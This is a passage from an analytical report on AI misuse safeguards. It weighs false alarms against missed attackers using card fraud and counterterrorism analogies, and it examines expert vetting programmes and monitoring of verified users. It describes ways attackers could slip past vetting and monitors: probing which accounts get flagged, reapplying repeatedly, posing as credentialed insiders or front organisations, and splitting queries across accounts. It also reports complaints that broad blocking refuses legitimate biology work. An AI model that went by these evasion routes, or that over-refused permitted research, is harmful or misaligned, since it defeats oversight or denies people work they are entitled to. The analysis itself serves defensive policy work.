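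Whether 2.5% is good enough depends on what the bank does with a flagged payment. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives an average loss of £158 per case of fraud on British cards in 2025. If asking a customer to confirm a flagged payment costs the bank £1 in time and messages, it spends about £40 on false alarms for each £158 fraud it stops. If the bank instead declines flagged payments and loses £20 in business for each customer it wrongly declines, false alarms cost about £800 per fraud stopped, and it would do better to ignore the flags. These estimates are rough because they combine a European base rate with a British average loss.

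Wrongful declines may cost much more than £20. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* gives them a weight of 13 because an offended customer may leave for good. If that weight means one wrongful decline costs as much as 13 missed frauds, a bank should decline a payment only when it is at least 93% sure of fraud. Mastercard's *Sharpening card fraud defenses in the age of risk* describes a study in which 69% of participants named false alarms as a major concern for their executives and 53% named fraud losses.

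Confirmation, by contrast, takes little effort. *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* (Schneier, 2005) counts card fraud detection among the successes of data mining because a false alarm leads only to a phone call, which customers don't resent if it happens rarely. British banks prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025, more than twice what they lost.

Banks also have far more confirmed cases to learn from than AI developers do. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, matched 111,897 fraud reports to transactions at the Spanish bank BBVA. They trained a model on patterns in each card's history and cut false alarms by 54% compared with the bank's existing system.

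Confirmation has limits even for banks. UK Finance reports that one-time passcodes have helped reduce the average loss, which was £410 in 2015. It also reports that criminals now trick customers into revealing the codes, and that the number of cases has reached a record. The European Union's banking authority (EBA, 2025) likewise found that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, but that criminals are manipulating payers more often.

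An AI developer faces a harder problem than a bank, because the person it questions is the suspect. A bank can ask the cardholder, who knows whether he made the payment and wants to stop the thief. If a classifier flags a virologist, she can explain what her experiment is for, but an expert attacker can give the same explanation. Useful confirmation would have to come from somebody else, such as an employer. The example of card fraud therefore supports acting on weak evidence when the response is only a minor burden, but it gives little reason to think that questioning users will reveal the attackers.

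### Searching databases for terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies considered searching records of purchases, travel and phone calls for patterns that might reveal terrorists. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argued that this would fail. Marketers and banks learn from thousands or millions of past cases, but major terrorist attacks happen only once every few years, and each is different. A search that wrongly flagged 1% of Americans would also overwhelm investigators with 3 million false alarms.

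In one of their examples, Hank Asher, who owned an information service, searched its records shortly after the attacks for people who might have ties to terrorists, using ethnicity and religion among other criteria. His final list of 1,200 names included five of the 19 hijackers. With 19 hijackers among 300 million people, that is a likelihood ratio of about 66,000, more than 600 times that of the detector in the million-user example. Precision was still only 0.4%, even though Asher had the advantage of knowing who had carried out the attacks.

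Schneier also expected false alarms to make such searches useless. In his view, data mining works best when attacks are reasonably common and follow a clear profile, and when alarms take little work to check, but terrorism meets none of these conditions.

Taipale replied that such calculations assume a single test with serious consequences for everyone it flags, whereas real systems work in stages and each flag leads only to a closer look. These systems can also learn from activities that often precede an attack, such as identity theft or buying weapons, which are much more common than attacks. He cited research in which staged designs greatly reduced false alarms, but acknowledged that their drawbacks in real use needed more study. Harper (2007) told the Senate that secrecy made it difficult for outsiders to determine which programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

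If an AI developer uses flags to start investigations or report people to the police, nearly all the critics' arguments apply. An automatic fallback, by contrast, takes no investigator's time and involves no accusation. It also doesn't require a profile of attackers, because the classifier only has to recognise a dangerous subject.

Jonas and Harper accept low precision when mistakes do little harm. They note that more than 90% of the people marketers target don't respond, but each wasted letter costs only about a dollar. Scientific American makes a similar point about fire alarms, most of which are false but cause little inconvenience.

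They also advised investigators to start from known suspects and trace their connections. The authorities already suspected two of the hijackers, who shared addresses, phone numbers and credit cards with others in the group. A developer can do the same by starting from a banned account and looking for accounts linked to it, which is how Anthropic connected the smallpox-family application to a reseller.

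### The case for broad blocking

An engineered epidemic would be so much worse than a fallback that even a slightly useful block could be worth having. Righetti's central figures imply that a trained biologist who tried to start an epidemic would cause 65,000 deaths on average (20% × 65% × 20% × 2.5 million). If a block reduced his chance of success by one part in a thousand, it would save 65 lives on average.

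In the million-user example, that would give about 1,000 innocent people one fallback each. If each loses 15 minutes, the total is 250 hours. At a base rate of 1 in 3 million, the total is 7,500 hours, or about four years of one person's work, which still seems worth losing to save 65 lives.

A mistaken block is also easier to undo than a missed attack. A developer can relax a rule that turns out to be too strict, as Anthropic did two months after launching Fable 5, but nobody can recall a virus once it has been released. This is a reason to start with a broad block while the developer is still learning what a new model can do. Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* argues that the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff still holds attackers back, but less than it used to.

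Counting only the attackers caught leaves out those the block discourages from trying. If it discourages ten for each one it catches, it stops 11 attackers per catch, and the harm averted per attacker needs to be only about 92 times the harm done by a wrongful flag, instead of 1,010 times. Attackers who try to avoid detection may also reveal themselves. Taipale describes how British forces in Northern Ireland set up roadblocks on main roads and then watched the side roads for drivers who turned off.

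Deterrence is hard to demonstrate, however. A developer that catches no attackers may have deterred them all, or there may have been none. Some of the attackers it deterred may be using another company's model instead.

Expert opinion supports concern about biological weapons more clearly than it supports blocking experts. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security specialists. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. But the specialists thought the main threat was AI helping less-skilled attackers and states. A narrow rule against known weapons already covers much of the help that less-skilled attackers need.

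### The case against it

In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, written while Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, an anonymous biologist objected that the model's safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist warned that such safeguards on every new model could hold back a technology that might greatly speed up the discovery of new treatments.

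Lost research can also lead to deaths. Suppose a broad block delays a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a year. If there are 10 attackers among the million users and blocking each one saves 65 lives, the block saves about 640 lives, and delaying the treatment by eight months would cancel that benefit. At a base rate of 1 in 3 million, the block saves only about 20 lives, and a delay of just over a week would cancel it.

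In cybersecurity, a wrongful block can directly help attackers. If a model refuses to look for a flaw in an engineer's software, a criminal may find the flaw first. The harm is then far greater than the few minutes she spent rewriting her request.

Blocked users can also switch to other models. The biologist expects that restrictions would delay access to the most advanced capabilities by less than a year, because of Chinese models. The Belfer Center notes that open-source models are outside companies' safety systems. An attacker who switches to one of these loses little if the new model is nearly as capable, and the original developer can no longer see what he is doing. Honest experts who switch will be using models with weaker safeguards, where attackers will be even harder to spot among them.

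The biologist's most general objection is that imagining a catastrophe doesn't justify a restriction. Multiplying Righetti's figures of 65,000 deaths and 0.3 attackers per million trained biologists gives about 0.02 expected deaths per biologist per year. If a life is valued at $10 million, each biologist imposes a risk of about $200,000 a year, more than most biologists earn. Taken alone, this figure would justify closing every biology department in the world.

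The calculation wrongly leaves out everything biologists contribute, including vaccines against natural epidemics. It also treats the product of several guesses as a measurement. A defender of broad blocking can avoid both mistakes by comparing the harm the block does with the risk it removes. The "one part in a thousand" in the case for blocking is also a guess, and the true figure might be zero for a model whose help attackers can get elsewhere.

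The biologist also argues that progress in biology depends more on slow experiments than on thinking, which limits how much even a very intelligent model can speed it up. If so, an attacker gains little from the model, but honest researchers also lose little when a developer blocks their access to it.

### What would change the answer

Both sides could accept the rule and still disagree about the numbers. The most useful number to measure is how much a block reduces an expert's chance of success. A developer could measure this by giving trained biologists a difficult but harmless project and assigning each of them the blocked model, the unblocked model, or the best model freely available elsewhere. If those with the freely available model did as well as those with the unblocked one, the block would prevent almost no harm, however severe the attack.

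The same trial would help measure how much blocking would hurt honest experts, because they want the same kinds of help as attackers. If the biologists worked much faster with the unblocked model, blocking it would greatly slow both attackers and honest researchers. A more capable model therefore doesn't automatically strengthen the case for blocking, because it raises both H and C.

A trial can't measure the base rate or how many attackers a block deters, and these may remain the hardest points to settle. But a developer can also reduce the harm its mistakes cause. If verified access lifted the block for nine in ten honest experts and for no attackers, the harm averted per attacker would need to be only about 100 times the harm from a wrongful flag to justify the block.

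## Does vetting experts in advance improve the odds?

Verified access splits a developer's users into two groups with different base rates of attackers. Suppose 900,000 of the million users in the example pass vetting, including only 2 of the 10 attackers. The other 100,000 users then include 8 attackers, or 1 in 12,500, compared with 1 in 100,000 before the split.

Among the unverified users, the usual detector flags 7.9 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. Precision there is about 0.8%, eight times what it was for the whole population. If the developer stops applying the detector to verified users, the number of innocent people flagged falls from 10,000 to 1,000. But 2 attackers now work under looser safeguards, and with worse vetting there would be more:

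| Attackers who pass vetting | Attackers caught among unverified users | Precision among unverified users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 2 | 7.9 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.1% |

Even if 8 of the 10 attackers pass the vetting, precision among the unverified users doubles. A developer that looked only at precision would think the vetting had worked, although most of the attackers would find the model easier to misuse. Vetting improves precision as long as attackers pass less often than honest experts, who here pass nine times in ten.

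The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the general result:

odds among unverified users = odds before vetting × (share of attackers left unverified ÷ share of legitimate experts left unverified)

In the good case, this ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. With 8 attackers verified, it is 20% divided by 10%, or 2.

Whether the programme is worthwhile depends on how many attackers pass the vetting. In the starting case from the discussion of blocking, a flag costs an innocent user $25 and stopping an attacker averts $100,000 of harm. Exempting verified users spares about 9,000 innocent people a flag, which is worth $225,000. If 2 attackers pass, the detector no longer stops them and the developer gives up about $198,000 of averted harm, so the programme is just worth having. If 8 attackers pass, the developer gives up about $792,000 and would do better without the programme.

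The result of this calculation depends on how many attackers pass the vetting and how much the looser safeguards let them do. The rise in precision doesn't affect it, because the detector flags the same unverified people with or without the programme.

### What the developers check

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced cyber capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model in April to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

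Since 6 October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
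| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users covered | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work, and organisations also state that their accounts have basic protections.

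Red Team Access requires more evidence. An established testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. A company's own testing team must document its security programme and its testers' skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Organisations must also attest that they run background checks. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

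The company prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. Its biology safeguards also stay in place, so a verified security engineer gets no extra help with virology.

Members of Project Glasswing move to Specialized Access. If each of the roughly 200 organisations filled its 25 places, that would cover about 5,000 people. Removing 5,000 honest people from a population of a million hardly changes the base rate among the rest, so the programme can help its members a great deal but barely improves precision for everyone else.

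Anthropic's biology programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, is newer. In late August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. The programme gives professionals safeguards designed for research and development and leaves all other safeguards in place, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. At that time, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and was working with the government to expand access. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2, and the programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models.

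OpenAI runs its own programmes for both fields. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. It considers their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the model. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse.

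OpenAI lets customers use its Trusted Access for Cyber programme only for their own staff and approved purposes. Its terms forbid unauthorised access, credential theft and destructive software, among other things, but permit authorised testing that doesn't enable real-world harm.

Neither Anthropic's description of its cyber programme nor OpenAI's description of its life-science programme gives the number of applicants accepted or rejected. Even those figures would not show how many attackers pass vetting. A developer that rejects 30% of applicants might be stopping most attackers, or it might be rejecting small honest firms with poor paperwork.

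### Monitoring after approval

A developer that keeps watching verified users can still catch some of the attackers its vetting missed. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain data, and by default its staff may review what the automated monitors flag. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention because detecting misuse depends on connecting data across time and accounts, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

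Verified identity makes it easier to connect activity across accounts. In an earlier example, an attacker spread 115 weakly suspicious queries over five accounts, and the odds that the user was an attacker reached only about 1 to 10,000 for each account. If the developer knows that the same person holds all five and still has the queries, it can combine the evidence and reach even odds.

But some customers who already have an exemption from data retention can keep it in the cyber programme. Anthropic loosens the safeguards for these customers without keeping the stored records it considers necessary for detection. The company plans to replace this arrangement with automated monitoring of data stored in the customer's own cloud infrastructure. The customer would carry out any human review by default.

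This could work well when one employee misuses a model at an honest company, since the employer wants to catch him and knows what his job involves. It would work badly if the whole organisation were a front for an attacker, because the reviewers would work for the attacker. The developer would have to detect such a customer during vetting or rely on the automated monitoring.

### Attackers with real credentials

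Identity documents, certificates and employment records show who somebody is and what they are trained to do, but not what they want. The scientist most able to misuse a model may also have the best credentials.

The anthrax letters of 2001 are the best-known possible example of an attack by a legitimate expert. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the letters infected 22 people and put 32,000 on preventive antibiotics. The US Department of Justice concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins had sent them and acted alone. He had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, and he had helped investigators analyse the attack. A check of his employer, degree and publications would have found a qualified scientist doing legitimate defensive work.

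No court tested the case against him, because he died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors filed charges. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from, and some of his former colleagues doubted his guilt. If the government was right, the attack shows that an insider can pass every check of competence and employment. Otherwise, nobody knows who sent the letters, so we can learn little about insiders from them.

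Suppose all ten attackers in the example have ordinary jobs at recognised institutions, as honest experts do, and the developer checks only employment. Nine in ten of each group pass. Precision among the unverified users stays at 0.1%, and nine attackers get looser safeguards. The developer would have spent money on vetting that made the model more useful to 900,000 honest people but also more dangerous.

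A state weapons programme can give its scientists even better credentials: a real laboratory, a long list of publications and a director who confirms everything they say. A reference from the employer is useless if the employer runs the programme. Anthropic cites the US Intelligence Community's assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

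Vetting an organisation also reveals little about each person in it. Suppose the 900,000 verified users work for 1,000 organisations with 900 users each. A developer could investigate 1,000 organisations fairly thoroughly, but it would have to rely on them to know their own staff. Anthropic's Defense Access has no default limit on users, and on some plans it applies to everyone in the organisation. Red Team Access is stricter because an administrator can add only people on the team named in the application.

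Evidence about the project can be stronger than evidence about the person. In cybersecurity, the owner of the system being tested can provide that evidence, but biology rarely has a comparable outside party. A safety committee can confirm that it approved an experiment, but it may not know what the results are for, and it usually belongs to the same institution as the researcher.

### Trusted travellers and carnival booths

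Airports faced a similar problem before AI developers did. A trusted-traveller programme gives lighter screening to passengers who have passed a background check, so staff can spend more time on everyone else. In *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program in the Presence of Attempted Attacker Exploitation and Compromise* (2012), a study for the research organisation RAND, Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette analysed what happens when attackers try to enrol. They found that these attempts lower a programme's maximum benefit but don't always eliminate the benefit.

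To see why, suppose ordinary screening catches 60% of attackers. Under a trusted-traveller programme, lighter screening catches 40% of the attackers who have enrolled, and the staff time saved helps catch 70% of those who haven't. If no attackers enrol, the overall rate rises to 70%. If a third of them enrol, it stays at 60%, and if 80% enrol, it falls to 46%.

An AI developer can shift its reviewers' time in the same way. Exempting verified users from the detector cuts the queue in the million-user example from about 10,000 files to about 1,000. With the same 5,000 hours, specialists could spend five hours on each file instead of 30 minutes. Whether this makes up for the attackers who pass vetting depends on how much more the specialists would find in five hours, which nobody has measured.

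Attackers can also learn from how a system treats them. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) makes this argument about the profiling system that American airports then used to choose passengers for extra searches. A terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights to see which of them were searched, then give the real mission to someone the system had repeatedly let through. A system with a fixed profile can therefore do worse than one that chooses passengers at random.

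For example, suppose an airport can search 10% of passengers. If it chooses them all at random, every attacker has a 10% chance of being searched. If it instead searches the 8% of passengers who fit a profile and chooses the other 2% at random from everyone else, an attacker who knows he doesn't fit the profile has only about a 2% chance of being searched.

Vetting for AI access gives applicants similar feedback, because they learn whether they passed. Anthropic publishes its requirements and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Honest applicants need the published requirements and the second chance, since many will have forgotten a document or chosen the wrong account. But if an attacker had an independent one-in-five chance of passing on each attempt, about two-thirds of attackers would pass within five attempts. A developer can reduce this risk by judging each new application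 together with the applicant's earlier ones.

Random checks on verified users avoid the problem of a known profile, since no credential lowers the chance of being chosen. But they take many hours of review for each attacker caught when attackers are rare. Reviewing 0.1% of the 900,000 verified users each month takes 450 hours at 30 minutes per file, or 5,400 hours a year. Each of the 2 verified attackers would have only about a 1.2% chance of being chosen that year. At this rate, random checks may deter some attackers but will seldom catch one.

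### Square-root weighting

A developer could instead concentrate its checks on the riskier group. The computational scientist William Press showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009) that checking people in proportion to how likely they are to be attackers can be no more efficient than choosing them at random. This holds when checks are repeated and the checker keeps no record of whom it has already examined.

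Let p be the probability that a given person is the attacker, and q the share of checks that go to that person. If that person is the attacker, finding them takes 1/q checks on average. The overall average number of checks is therefore the sum of p/q over all the people.

1. If the checker treats everyone in a population of N people equally, q is 1/N for each person. The sum is N.
2. If the checker sets q equal to p, each person adds exactly 1 to the sum. The sum is again N.
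3. The sum is smallest when moving a few checks from one person to another no longer helps. This happens when p/q² is the same for everyone, so q must be proportional to the square root of p.

Suppose one attacker remains to be found among the million users. There is an 80% chance that he is among the 100,000 unverified users and a 20% chance that he is among the 900,000 verified ones. Each unverified user is then 36 times as likely to be the attacker as each verified user. Square-root weighting means checking each unverified user six times as often as each verified user, because six is the square root of 36.

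| How the developer chooses whom to check | Share of checks on verified users | Average checks if he is unverified | Average checks if he is verified | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 90% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 20% | 125,000 | 4,500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 60% | 250,000 | 1,500,000 | 500,000 |

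Checking people in proportion to their risk finds an unverified attacker quickly, but it repeatedly examines the same innocent unverified people while a verified attacker goes unnoticed. Checking in proportion to the square root of risk halves the average time to find an attacker. It also puts most of the checks on the verified group, because that group is much larger.

An AI developer can do better than Press's checker because it can record whom it has examined. If reviewers always recognise the attacker when they check them and nobody's intentions change, the developer should check each unverified user once and then start on the verified ones. This takes about 150,000 checks on average. In practice, a reviewer may miss the attacker, or an honest user may later become one. The developer then has to repeat its checks, and this strengthens the case for spreading them widely.

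### Who is left out

Honest experts can fail vetting because they lack institutional backing. An independent security researcher can get Anthropic's Defense Access, but however skilled she is, she can't get the higher levels that allow penetration testing and writing exploits. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A skilled tester who has just started a one-person company may have the evidence of recent work, but she fails the other two requirements.

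Applicants to OpenAI's life-science programme have to go through an account representative, which excludes laboratories that have no service agreement with the company. Even scientists who can prove their careers may not get access to stronger models. In August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world and verified the head of each laboratory that applied. Biologists and chemists on the plan still had to use the weaker Opus models for professional research.

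Vetting also wrongly rejects some eligible applicants. Anthropic acknowledged that it expected this in an earlier description of its cyber programme. Applicants whom Anthropic accepts for a lower level can use that level while they wait for a decision on a higher one, and everyone else can keep using the generally available models.

Some of those left out can get help indirectly. Anthropic allows approved firms to use Claude to do security work for customers. The firm's staff review the results before customers receive them, and customers never use the model themselves. A small hospital could have its systems tested this way without employing a security team, though it would have to pay the firm. An independent researcher who wants to explore her own ideas would gain little.

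Leaving out honest experts also makes vetting less useful for detection. Suppose small institutions and whole countries don't qualify, so only 500,000 of the million users can pass, including 2 attackers. The other 500,000 users include 8 attackers, and the detector flags about 5,000 innocent people to catch 7.9 of them. Precision is about 0.16%, compared with 0.8% when 900,000 users could pass.

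A developer also shouldn't treat a missing credential as a sign of guilt. Even in the good case, only 1 in 12,500 unverified users is an attacker. A missing credential, like a hidden location, is no evidence of guilt for scientists in countries where the developer doesn't offer its programme. Those scientists could qualify only if the developer found a way to vet them, perhaps with help from a foreign university or government it trusts.
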